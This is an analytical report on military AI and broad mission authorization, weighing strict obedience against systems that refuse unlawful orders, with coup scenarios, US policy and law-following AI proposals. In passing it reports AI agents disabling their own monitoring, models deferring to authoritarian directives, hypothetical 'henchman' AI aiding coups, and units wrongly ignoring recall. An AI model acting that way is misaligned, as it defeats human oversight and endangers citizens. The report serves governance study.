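# Broad Mission Authorization and Whether Military AI Should Refuse Unlawful Orders

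## Broad orders and the choices they leave to the system

Autonomous military systems are machines that can choose and carry out actions, including the use of force, without a person directing each one. Commanders give them missions much as they do human units, by naming a goal, an area and a period. Soldiers on such a mission must still obey the law, and many legal systems expect them to refuse obviously illegal orders. Whether a machine should also refuse is a question for both AI governance and military ethics. The main worry is that an automated force could let a president or general seize power in their own country, or keep it after losing an election, without the thousands of cooperating soldiers and police this has usually required.

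There are three main answers to whether military AI should refuse unlawful orders. Under strict obedience, the system carries out every properly authenticated order, and humans alone judge whether the order is legal. A second answer is to build systems that refuse unlawful orders. A third is to put the safeguards outside the system, in physical limits and in how people share control over it. All three respond to the fact that a person who approves a mission leaves most of the later choices to the machine.

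Nuclear weapons make a useful contrast because the dangerous act, a launch, is rare and discrete. It happens at a known moment, so engineers can put a lock in front of it. Many US weapons carry permissive action links, which keep the arming circuits from working until someone enters the right code. One objective of the Department of Defense's nuclear surety programme is to prevent "inadvertent or unauthorized use", and a department directive bars holders of one sensitive clearance from the two-person teams that control access to a weapon. The warhead makes no choices, so these controls do not depend on how it would behave if it had latitude.

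An autonomous force acts continuously for hours or days. It patrols, watches, blocks roads, issues warnings, follows people and sometimes fires, and most of these acts look ordinary one at a time. A mission can require a code and two officers to start, but requiring them for every act within it would make the force a remotely operated one and remove much of the reason for building it.

In this report, broad authorization (some writers prefer "coarse authorization") means human approval of a mission or goal, with the particular acts left to the system. A checkpoint is a point where the system cannot proceed until a human approves. A disposition is a stable tendency, produced by training or programming, to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Refusal means declining to carry out all or part of an order because it conflicts with a rule that the system ranks higher.

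In a hypothetical mission, a commander orders a force of 2,000 air and ground units to secure a capital district for 72 hours. Each unit makes one consequential choice every ten minutes, such as whether to let a car through a cordon, follow someone who turned back, or treat a raised object as a weapon. That comes to 432 choices per unit and 864,000 for the force, all under one approval. Ten reviewers working around the clock, each checking one choice a minute, would see 43,200 of them, or 5%. If only one in 10,000 of the rest broke the law, the mission would still include about 82 unlawful acts. Checking every choice at that pace would take 200 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 600 people on eight-hour shifts.

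The result depends heavily on the assumed pace. If each unit faced a consequential choice only once every 200 minutes, the same ten reviewers could review every choice.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that dispositions matter has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans approve only the mission.
2. There are lawful and unlawful ways to carry the mission out.
3. Nobody reviews most of the choices between those ways in time to change them.
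4. So what the system is disposed to do settles those choices.

The first premise describes a design decision that a military could make differently. US policy allows for weapons that fit the premise. Since 2012 the Pentagon has defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose targets and attack them on its own after someone has switched it on. Human Rights Watch (2023) found this definition largely unchanged in the current policy. That policy, the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. These officials approve a type of weapon and a commander later approves a use of it, but neither approval covers the individual act.

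The directive contains something close to a checkpoint. Testing and training must provide sufficient confidence that a system will complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. A system that cannot do so must stop the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Scharre (2023), annotating the text for the think tank CNAS, noted that the geographic limit was new and that the drafters had softened "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence". The requirement to stop or get input applies only when a system is about to exceed these limits, so an unlawful act well within them would not trigger it.

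A stricter design would make the first premise false for the decisions that matter most. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that autonomy belongs to particular functions, and that having some autonomous functions does not make a whole system autonomous. They would give software wide latitude in sorting intelligence but require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. They concede that this takes time but think the delay is worthwhile. Their critics would answer that some engagements happen too fast for human approval, and that approval requires a working radio link, so a unit whose link is jammed must either stop or continue without approval.

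Those replies are much stronger for a ship under missile attack than for a force in the capital district. A force holding government buildings against mostly unarmed citizens controls its own communications and can usually wait a minute. If it runs without checkpoints, someone with authority over it probably preferred that.

The second premise is true of most broad missions but fails in two cases. In the first, the task leaves the machine almost no choice. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, offered the landmine as an early case of weapon autonomy in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. A mine responds to one trigger in one way, so whoever lays it has already decided everything it will do, lawful or not. In the second, the mission has no lawful version, such as keeping an elected legislature from meeting so that a defeated president can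 stay in office, and what matters is whether the system takes part at all. "Secure the district" falls between the two. A unit could hold a cordon by warning people and waiting, or by shooting whoever approaches, and either would carry out the order.

A sensible commander would not pick cases for review at random, which complicates the simple arithmetic of the third premise. Software could rank the choices by risk and send reviewers the worst. If 1% of the 864,000 raised a serious legal question, ten reviewers could give each of those 8,640 cases five minutes. This only partly answers the example, because the software ranks each case before any human sees it. If it mistakes a mourner's folded umbrella for a rifle and rates the shot as routine self-defence, the case never reaches the reviewers. With triage, the outcome depends as much on the system's disposition to notice and report problems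 as on its disposition to behave well.

Even when review happens, it can accomplish little. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that short decision windows and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, turn nominal supervision into rubber-stamping. The group is an advocacy organisation and puts the point strongly, but *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that the underlying effect is well documented in research on human-machine teams. It adds that generative models present their recommendations fluently, with exact coordinates and ranked targets, which invites still more deference. It is harder to say how large the effect is in a working command post.

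More reviewers would not help if they are in on the plan. In a seizure of power, an act can be what the commander wants and still be illegal, so checking it against the commander's wishes does not show that it is lawful.

As stated, the argument is weakest in its step to the conclusion, which assumes that the system settles whatever a reviewer does not. Other things also constrain a force. Fuel and ammunition limit how long a unit can act and how much harm it can do. A geofence, a software or hardware boundary on where a unit may operate, keeps it out of certain places. Monitoring can alert a commander to a problem, and recall can end it. The US directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate a system's functions. The prospect of a trial may stop an officer from giving a reckless order.

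Each of these measures stops some acts but not others. A geofence around the parliament keeps units out of the chamber but doesn't affect how they treat the crowd outside. Recall works well against a blockade, which lasts for hours, but badly against a shot, which is over before anyone has looked at the video. It also requires someone with the authority and the will to recall the force. Later punishment applies only to people, and it deters least in the case at issue, a coup, because the leaders expect that if they succeed they will control the courts that would try them.

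So the system's dispositions settle only the choices that no limit, reviewer or recall catches in time. These will tend to be quick, irreversible acts inside the permitted area that look routine to the flagging software. The number of such acts in a mission depends on the force and its safeguards, and a slow-moving force with tight limits and honest overseers might have few.

However, even a small number can matter more with machines than with soldiers. Soldiers differ in temper and conscience, and a few bad ones among two thousand do limited harm. But units that run the same model share its faults, so a bad disposition will tend to appear in every unit that meets the situation that triggers it. The same is true of a good disposition, so some people see an opportunity as well as a danger.

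### Unlawful orders and unlawful execution

Two different failures are easily confused. In the first, the order itself is unlawful, as when a commander tells the force to arrest the opposition's members of parliament before a vote. In the second, the order is lawful but its execution is not. The government has good reason to secure the district, perhaps after a bombing, but units then fire on people who pose no threat, without any human having ordered them to shoot.

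Refusal directly addresses only the first of these cases. A system that refuses unlawful orders can decline to make the arrests. In the second case it has received no order it ought to refuse, and a force that reliably refuses criminal orders could still carry out legitimate ones brutally. The system also needs a disposition to choose lawful means and the competence to recognise them. Refusal and the choice of means overlap when a unit partway through a lawful mission finds that the next step would require an unlawful act, since declining that step means refusing part of the order. But where both lawful and unlawful means are available, as they are at the cordon, the system has to choose lawful ones.

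Vague orders can also help a commander hide unlawful intent. "Make sure there is no disruption on Thursday" is lawful on its face and would pass a test that looked only at the wording of orders. But a system strongly inclined to infer and satisfy its commander's unstated wishes might choose unlawful means on its own, and the commander could later deny having asked for them.

Civilian AI systems have already strayed far from their instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had treated routine instructions as permission for acts nobody had approved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

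### How far practice has moved

Most of the military AI in the news in 2026 is of a different kind from the force in the example. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about "military AI" lump together systems with little in common, and that a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. It separates decision support, in which software processes data to help a person decide, from AI inside weapons, which it divides into three cases: software that takes over the last stretch of targeting, for instance after a weapon loses its link to the operator; systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement; and swarms. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, made a similar distinction for Task & Purpose between AI that supports the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. The argument about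 dispositions applies fully only to AI that controls the kill chain.

Support has become extensive. The main US system is Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone imagery with a yellow box on the user's screen. When the user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, showing the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user then orders the strike and watches the result through the same interface. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's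 everything app* (2026) reports that by September 2026 all US combatant commands were using Maven and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting.

Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, was the first large test. CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets on the first day, ten times what was possible before Maven. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gives a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, Stanley describes AI's part in using over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

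These figures allow a rough comparison with the example. A thousand targets in a day is about 42 an hour, and 13,000 in 38 days is about 14. The invented force makes 12,000 choices an hour, nearly 300 times the rate of the campaign's first day, although a single strike involves several choices, so the two counts are not quite equivalent. At the reported pace, human approval of every strike is feasible. Twenty people working without a break could have given each of the first day's thousand targets almost half an hour of one person's attention. But that margin could shrink quickly. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on the programme for a pace of 5,000 targets in a single day, which would leave the same 20 people under six minutes for each.

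It is much less clear whether people used the time they had. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims seem to describe different stages of the work, and neither measures how long a person examined a target before approving it, which the third premise depends on.

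Officials maintain that people made the decisions. At the conference Breaking Defense covered, Stanley said that a human always analyses the situation and applies context and legal intent. A source familiar with Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven has used, told CBS News that its main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports and that humans still drove targeting. Anthropic's terms of use required humans to make any decisions on military targets. The company and the Pentagon have since fallen out over restrictions of this kind.

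Human approval did not prevent a strike on the first day that killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports critics' claim that overreliance on AI led to targeting errors and needless civilian deaths. The reported cause of the school strike is out-of-date intelligence, which can mislead targeting staff whether or not they use software, so the case is weak evidence for or against AI. It does show a limit on what refusal could achieve, because a system with the same outdated data would have classified the school as a military target and had no basis for refusing.

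Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing page, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from two human rights organisations, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon, so their testimony is best taken as informed criticism. It applies to the real-world counterpart of the third premise, in which a person clicks "approve" but the click may not amount to a check.

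Fully autonomous force is at an earlier stage, but it is no longer confined to research. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission placed on the record a New York Times article of 24 August 2026 whose headline attributes the deaths of three Ukrainians to a drone guided solely by AI. In the United States, Stanley told the House subcommittee in May that the department was testing Swarm Forge, a semi-autonomous swarm programme. Funding is growing much faster than the programmes. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops and fields uncrewed systems. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Senator Joni Ernst told a Senate hearing that month that the request for the group would rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Ernst, a Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee, added that the department was joining AI-driven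 targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace its directive on autonomous weapons "was not designed to contemplate".

The rules are changing. The 2023 directive says that the design of autonomous weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators, but it has never required a person to approve each engagement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon AI memo of January 2026 apparently removed even that requirement. An update of the directive was pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observed that "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems. The January strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier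 models within 30 days of their release, as Kane and Chaudhry report. If that schedule extended to the models that steer weapons, testers would have a month to learn how each new model tends to behave.

The organisation that would run such forces does not exist yet. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It is due to reach initial operational capability on 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo obtained by DefenseScoop (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Congress must pass a law to set up a new unified command. If it does not, the secretary can delegate the authorities already available, according to the memo.

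## The case for strict obedience

A strictly obedient system checks only who is giving an order, as the lock on a nuclear weapon does. Few writers defend this design in its pure form, but much of US policy leans towards it, and there are serious arguments for it.

### Democratic control

In a democracy, voters choose the civilians who command the armed forces and can later vote them out. Samuel Huntington, whose *The Soldier and the State* (1957) shaped the modern study of civil-military relations, wanted officers to form a politically neutral profession that advises whoever lawfully governs and then carries out the policy. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) compares civilians to an employer who cannot watch the staff all day. Officers may "work", doing what civilians want, or "shirk", delaying or following their own preferences, and civilians respond by monitoring and punishing them.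 Feaver also holds that elected civilians have a right to be wrong, meaning that generals must carry out a policy even if they think it foolish.

On this view, a machine that refuses orders is a shirking agent that nobody can punish. A president can replace a colonel who refuses, but a refusal trained into 2,000 units stays there until someone retrains them. It also gives the unelected engineers and lawyers who designed it a say over the use of force that no constitution granted them.

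The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) similarly tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, subject to waivers, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. The Pentagon's demand that suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models has the same aim. The worry is reasonable, since no democracy should want a private company to be able to switch off its army.

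A refusal could even help a coup. Suppose armed rebels occupy parliament and the elected president orders the force to retake it. If the system misjudges who the lawful authority is, perhaps because the rebels have shown it a forged court ruling, its refusal could let the coup succeed.

The main reply is that obedience protects democratic control only while the person giving the orders is acting lawfully. A president's authority comes from a constitution that also limits it. A president who lost an election and ordered the force to keep the winner out would still hold the codes, and a strictly obedient force would carry out the order. Feaver's "right to be wrong" covers unwise policies, which voters can punish at the next election, but it can hardly include a right to cancel that election. Huntington also left some room for disobedience. He thought that when an order's legality was disputed,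 officers should accept the courts' judgment if there was time to get one, and otherwise study the law and decide for themselves.

In ordinary times, defenders of obedience can rightly answer that a lawless president is a matter for courts, impeachment and elections. But a court that orders a president out of office needs police or soldiers to enforce its ruling, and it can't enforce that ruling if the only effective force obeys the president.

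If a military AI obeys every order that carries valid credentials, whoever decides which credentials it accepts and who can issue new ones gains at least as much power as someone who writes the rules for when it refuses. A usurper would then need only the credentials and a few people to keep the machines running.

Even the White House memorandum, which is meant to secure obedience, defines the chain of command as the line of authority used "to accomplish a lawful objective". Under a literal reading, an order with an unlawful objective has no chain of command behind it. The memorandum does not specify who decides whether an objective is lawful, and it does not direct any machine to refuse.

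There is some evidence that models trained to defer do not distinguish between legitimate and illegitimate authority. *Blind Refusal* (2026), from the newsletter Philosophy of Computing, describes tests in which language models were reluctant to help people evade or resist authoritarian directives. In a follow-up, the models deferred too much to authority, regardless of its source or content. The newsletter also cites a test by Andy Hall in which models were inclined to act on authoritarian directives. None of these tests involved weapons, and declining to help a citizen is different from obeying a general. Still, the results give little reason to expect a model trained to defer to stop when its commander breaks the law.

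### Responsibility and Directive 3000.09

No court can try a machine. The argument is that if machines only execute orders, a person ordered each unlawful act or failed to prevent it, and investigators know where to look. Annett and Giordano write that "the system performs; the human evaluates". They would keep a continuous record of what the system did, how it reached its decisions and what its operators told it, so that every action can be traced to people who must justify it. In *The human firewall*, a paper for the consultancy Nous Group, Baines states the same idea as a rule for commanders: using AI does not dilute their responsibility.

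A machine that screened orders could weaken human responsibility for their legality. An officer whose order went through might say that the system would have refused an illegal one, much as soldiers have pleaded that they were following superior orders. Staff lawyers might also check less carefully if they expected the machine to catch what they missed.

US policy assigns legal judgment to people. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, requires those who authorise, direct or operate them to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (the instructions on when troops may use force). The department's general counsel coordinates the legal review of weapons that need senior approval. Under the ethical principles that the directive incorporates, personnel remain responsible for how the department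 develops, deploys and uses AI. The directive's policy section does not require the weapon itself to judge whether an order is lawful, but it also does not forbid a weapon that declines some orders.

The White House memorandum, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it yet. The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI. According to the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, this places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. In a coup led from the top, the people responsible for judging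 legality would then all be subordinates of the coup's leader.

The 2023 directive also leaves out much of what an automated force might do at home. It covers only the Department of Defense, and Human Rights Watch points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. The directive exempts unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, so in the capital district example it would not cover the unarmed drones that follow people or the driverless trucks that block the roads. It also would not cover a similar force run by a federal police agency. Arresting legislators without firing a shot would mainly break constitutional and criminal law. The directive's list of rules for operators does not mention these laws, although other rules still bind the officers involved.

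The responsibility argument is strongest for single, specific orders. Broad authorization makes it harder to say who ordered what. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones start hunting for them one by one. If the swarm then breaks the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The swarm never refused an order, so obedience alone does not guarantee that a human will be held responsible for what happens.

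Obedient machines also reduce the number of people who can be held to account. A court can try everyone from the general to the rifleman when soldiers carry out a criminal order, but replacing those soldiers with machines may leave only a handful of people to try.

Humans can remain responsible for their orders even if a machine can refuse them. A law could state that a machine's compliance is not evidence that an order was legal, and prosecutors could use logged refusals as a record of who ordered what. Annett and Giordano insist on human judgment, but they also want designers to build legal and moral limits into the system's own "structure and logic". The worry that lawyers will become complacent is harder to answer, because people tend to rely on a machine that screens orders, whatever the law says.

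### Predictability

Military plans depend on units acting when they are supposed to. If a battalion crosses a river expecting drones to suppress the guns on the far bank, and the drones stop, the people in the boats may die. Human units fail too, but rarely all for the same reason at the same moment. If a certain sight would make one soldier in fifty hold fire, about two in a force of 100 would hesitate and the attack would go on. If 100 drones running the same model all see the same sight, and the model has a 2% chance of refusing in response, there is roughly a 2% chance of losing the whole force at once. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a commander can plan around two missing soldiers far more easily than around a small chance of having no drones.

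An enemy could make such a refusal much more likely. After capturing a drone or watching a few engagements, it might learn what triggers a refusal and stage it, for example by putting child-sized mannequins on an ammunition truck or painting a red cross on a command post. Baines warns that AI used in intelligence work may find a pattern without recognising that an adversary planted it, and mentions spoofed imagery and synthetic media among the methods. Similar tricks could fool a drone's camera. Soldiers would probably soon recognise the trick, while the drones might keep falling for it until someone updated the model. An enemy that expects to stop a force this easily also has less reason to fear it.

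These are real problems, but obedience is less predictable than it seems. A commander who orders a swarm to hold the far bank does not know exactly what it will do there, because the order leaves most of the choices to the machines. Enemies can also deceive obedient machines. An enemy who paints a red cross on a command post to stop an attack could also provoke an attack on a school by making it look like a barracks.

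Commanders already plan around things that their units will not do, such as bombing hospitals. The Pentagon also accepts weapons that stop automatically when they are about to exceed their time or area limits. The remaining question is which other conditions should make a weapon stop. A narrow rule that commanders know in advance and have seen applied in exercises would be much easier to plan around than a vague tendency to avoid harm. A unit that declines one strike can also report the refusal immediately and continue the rest of its mission.

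The argument is still strong in fast combat, where a ten-second pause can mean losing a ship. One compromise would be for military AI to obey strictly against foreign forces but refuse unlawful orders at home. But someone has to control the switch between the two modes, and a president who planned to use the AI at home would make sure to control it. The value of predictability also depends on who is making the plans. An officer defending a river crossing needs to know that the drones will act, but doubt about whether they will gives a general plotting a coup a reason not to try.

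### Safety, and why accepting a stop order is different

The safety argument comes more from AI research than from military thought. Developers cannot fully control what a model learns. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a model specification, a document that describes how a developer's AI should behave and that the developer uses in training. It concedes that training is difficult and that the model's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. A military AI trained to refuse unlawful orders may therefore refuse different orders from those the military intended. If its judgment is faulty and it acts against its operators, they may be unable to correct it. For example, an armed unit might wrongly decide that its legitimate commander is a usurper and ignore recall, which would in effect be mutiny.

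Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people change it. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* explains why this is both desirable and hard to get. People want to be able to change an AI's preferences later in case they specified them wrongly. But a rational agent has reason to resist, because once its preferences change, it will stop pursuing its current ones.

Allowing some exceptions to obedience may also make a system less obedient in other cases. *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics*, a LessWrong post, argues that putting Claude in a position where it must refuse correction will probably make it less obedient in general. The post infers this from related research into inoculation prompting, in which trainers explicitly ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. Because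 the argument is about refusing correction, it supports a rule that a system should always accept correction, which is weaker than a rule that it should carry out every order.

A system that carries out every order will also stop when told to, but a system can accept every stop order without carrying out every other order. Stopping only requires it to do less, while carrying out a harmful order requires it to do something new. Suppose a commander orders a unit at the cordon to fire on the crowd. The unit declines, reports its reason and holds its position. The commander then orders it to shut down, and it does. The commander has not been able to make it shoot, but can now send it for retraining, replace it or send soldiers instead.

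The safety argument depends mostly on the first property. Faulty judgment is most dangerous when nobody can correct it. Operators stay in control of a system that refuses an order, as long as it accepts shutdown and does not deceive them, lock them out or disable other units. Mistaken refusals can still kill people. If an air-defence battery wrongly refuses to intercept a missile, shutting it down afterwards is too late to save anyone. At the cordon, though, operators usually have time to try something else after a mistaken refusal, which they would not have after a mistaken shot.

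Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in draft on 14 September 2026 for the company's own models, combines the two properties in this way. Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) reports that the code's overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that models must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. A model that finishes a task by breaking the code has failed, so human control ranks above finishing the task.

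Yet the draft limits obedience. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports red lines that neither users nor operators can override, including bans on assisting cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A model should refuse an operator who asks for help planning an intrusion, and authorised people could still shut it down. Models must also stay within the bounds operators set and may not expand their goals on their own. Any sub-agents they delegate work to must follow safety limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions.

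The draft shows that a developer can write the two properties into one specification without contradiction, but not that training can produce them. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use it to guide model development from 2027. The draft is also a company's code for its own models, so it does not answer the objection that unelected people wrote the veto.

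Accepting every stop order can also help a coup succeed. Plotters could order the units guarding parliament to shut down and then walk in. If a force refused their orders, they could retrain it or load a more compliant model. Refusal would then delay them only until the retraining or replacement was finished, unless people outside the plot shared the authority to stop or modify the force.

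## The case for systems that refuse unlawful orders

People who plan a coup have always needed others to carry it out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that military AI could remove that need. This risk is the main reason to want machines that sometimes refuse orders. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom may refuse, stall or warn someone. Mature democracies rarely see coup attempts, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines took over the soldiers' work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer have to persuade anyone. This is called singular loyalty, a design or disposition that makes AI systems obey one person or a small group above the law and other authorities.

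As a hypothetical example, suppose a plot needs 200 soldiers and officers, each with a 2% chance of refusing in a way that exposes it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes the plot is less than 2%. If the plot needs only five technicians, each with the same 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 90%.

Soldiers watch each other when deciding whether to join a coup, and many will wait to see who is winning. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, as Davidson and colleagues point out, and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. Groups this small can win when the rest of the army stays out. So a plotter would not need to automate a whole army, and a few obedient battalions might be enough. This history also shows a limit of refusal, since a machine that declines to join a coup deprives the plotters of one weapon but does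 not stop the soldiers or machines that do join.

In one of their scenarios, a military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers while tensions with a rival power are rising. The head of state argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and everyone wants them deployed quickly. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances carry out an illegal order that makes a coup possible.

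This could happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the robots are built. The flaw could go unnoticed for years, because almost every order in training and peacetime service would be lawful. A robot that had learned to obey the law would behave identically to one that had learned to obey the president until the first unlawful order. Davidson and colleagues think militaries are unlikely to train AI specifically to take part in coups. They think it more likely that militaries will deploy AI that was never trained on coup scenarios but obeys when ordered to take part in one.

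This illustration assumes machines that can fully replace soldiers. But a rule for conflicts is missing even without such advanced technology, and the White House memorandum of June 2026 does not provide one for machines.

They propose training military AI to follow the applicable law and to refuse orders to break it, even when a military leader insists the orders are legal. More tentatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave the human army to handle any domestic uprising. A leader who wanted to shoot protesters would again have to persuade people to do it. They would also add a remote off-switch that runs on fixed code and does not depend on anything the AI has learned.

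Training a system to refuse unlawful orders addresses only some of the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe. It does not help if the system was secretly built to serve someone else, or if it is hacked. A leader might also persuade the system to comply. If the developers distrust its judgment and train it to follow the letter of the law, a leader with powerful AI advisers could search for a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. A single bad response from a weapon could be catastrophic, so Davidson and colleagues conclude that militaries should not deploy such systems until they are far more robust than the AI of 2025.

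### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, presents the most developed legal version of the idea. It argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey them even when a user orders otherwise. Such an agent is loyal to its user within the bounds of the law. Human agents already work on this basis, since an employee has no legal duty to carry out an unlawful instruction.

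O'Keefe and colleagues separate legal duties from rights, so that an AI can have duties without being treated as a person. The law already protects small children while asking very little of them, and the proposal for AI is the reverse. They call an entity that can act and bear duties a "legal actor", whether or not it has any rights. An AI agent qualifies because it can read a law, reason about it and change its behaviour accordingly. They write that if a knife could sense an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so, even though we do not blame ordinary knives for stabbings. The people behind the machine would still have their own obligation to make sure that it follows the law.

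One difficulty is that many crimes require a state of mind. Murder, for example, requires intent, and it is controversial whether a machine can intend anything. One reply is that an intention is arguably, in large part, a plan or disposition to bring something about, which a machine could have without any inner experience. This reply leaves open which legal test would work best.

The opposite of a law-following AI has been called an AI henchman. A henchman obeys the law only to keep its boss out of trouble. It may be scrupulous about small rules, like a drug smuggler who never speeds, but it will break any law when the expected benefit to the boss exceeds the risk. In ordinary times, the risk is high enough that both kinds of system would refuse most illegal orders, but they would behave differently in a coup. A henchman ordered to fire on the crowd at the cordon would estimate whether its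 commander is likely to be punished. If the coup seemed likely to succeed, it would fire, because punishment would be unlikely.

Proponents think the case is strongest for AI that exercises government power. A human official who breaks the law risks prison or a lawsuit, but those threats don't deter an AI agent. Legal immunities often prevent people from suing the government instead. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but would have nobody to sue if an AI warden did the same thing in a state with strong immunity.

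In another of their examples, which is closer to a coup, a president who is losing a re-election race in 2032 secretly orders a team of military AI agents, through an AI adviser, to assassinate the opposing candidate. Some judges and scholars read a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Trump v. United States*, as protecting a president from prosecution for such an order. Others dispute that reading, but the order would be unlawful either way. An AI henchman that expected immunity would have little reason to hold back, whereas a law-following agent would refuse. Because punishment afterwards is a weak safeguard here, O’Keefe and colleagues would require anyone who wants to deploy an AI agent in a sensitive government role to show beforehand that it follows the law.

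Their proposal also answers part of the complaint that refusal gives unelected engineers a veto. Legislatures and courts make the rules that a law-following system applies, and the law, unlike ethics, has procedures for settling disputes about its meaning. Engineers still influence how the system interprets those rules. The proposal lists as unresolved whether requiring such systems would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch.

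Two features of the proposal make it harder to apply to an automated force. First, it concerns software agents that do what a person can do at a computer. These agents may pilot drones remotely, but O'Keefe and colleagues treat robots as a separate field. An agent asked to list legislators to arrest has time to look up the constitution, while a robot at a cordon may have only a second. Second, the agent has to know what the law is, which can be unclear in the crises that matter. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion from the forecast *AI 2027* that military AI could sit out an ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. That works only if enough human soldiers are left. Sitting out also favours whoever already holds the parliament building, so it is not quite neutral.

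### Older proposals from the laws of war

Engineers were working on machine refusal long before language models could interpret laws. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin described an "ethical governor", a component that checks a robot's decision to fire before the weapon can act on it. The robot may fire only if its orders call for it and doing so violates no prohibition encoded from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The governor then searches for a weapon and firing position that would keep harm to civilians acceptably low, and blocks the shot if it finds none. In a simulated test, the governor kept a drone from firing on enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery.

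In Arkin's design, an operator could stop the robot from firing at any time, but making it fire against the governor's veto would require coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and a superior. Arkin thought it might be wiser to leave this option out altogether. No one could then force the robot to fire against the veto, though it could still fire wrongly on its own, for example if it mistook a civilian for a fighter.

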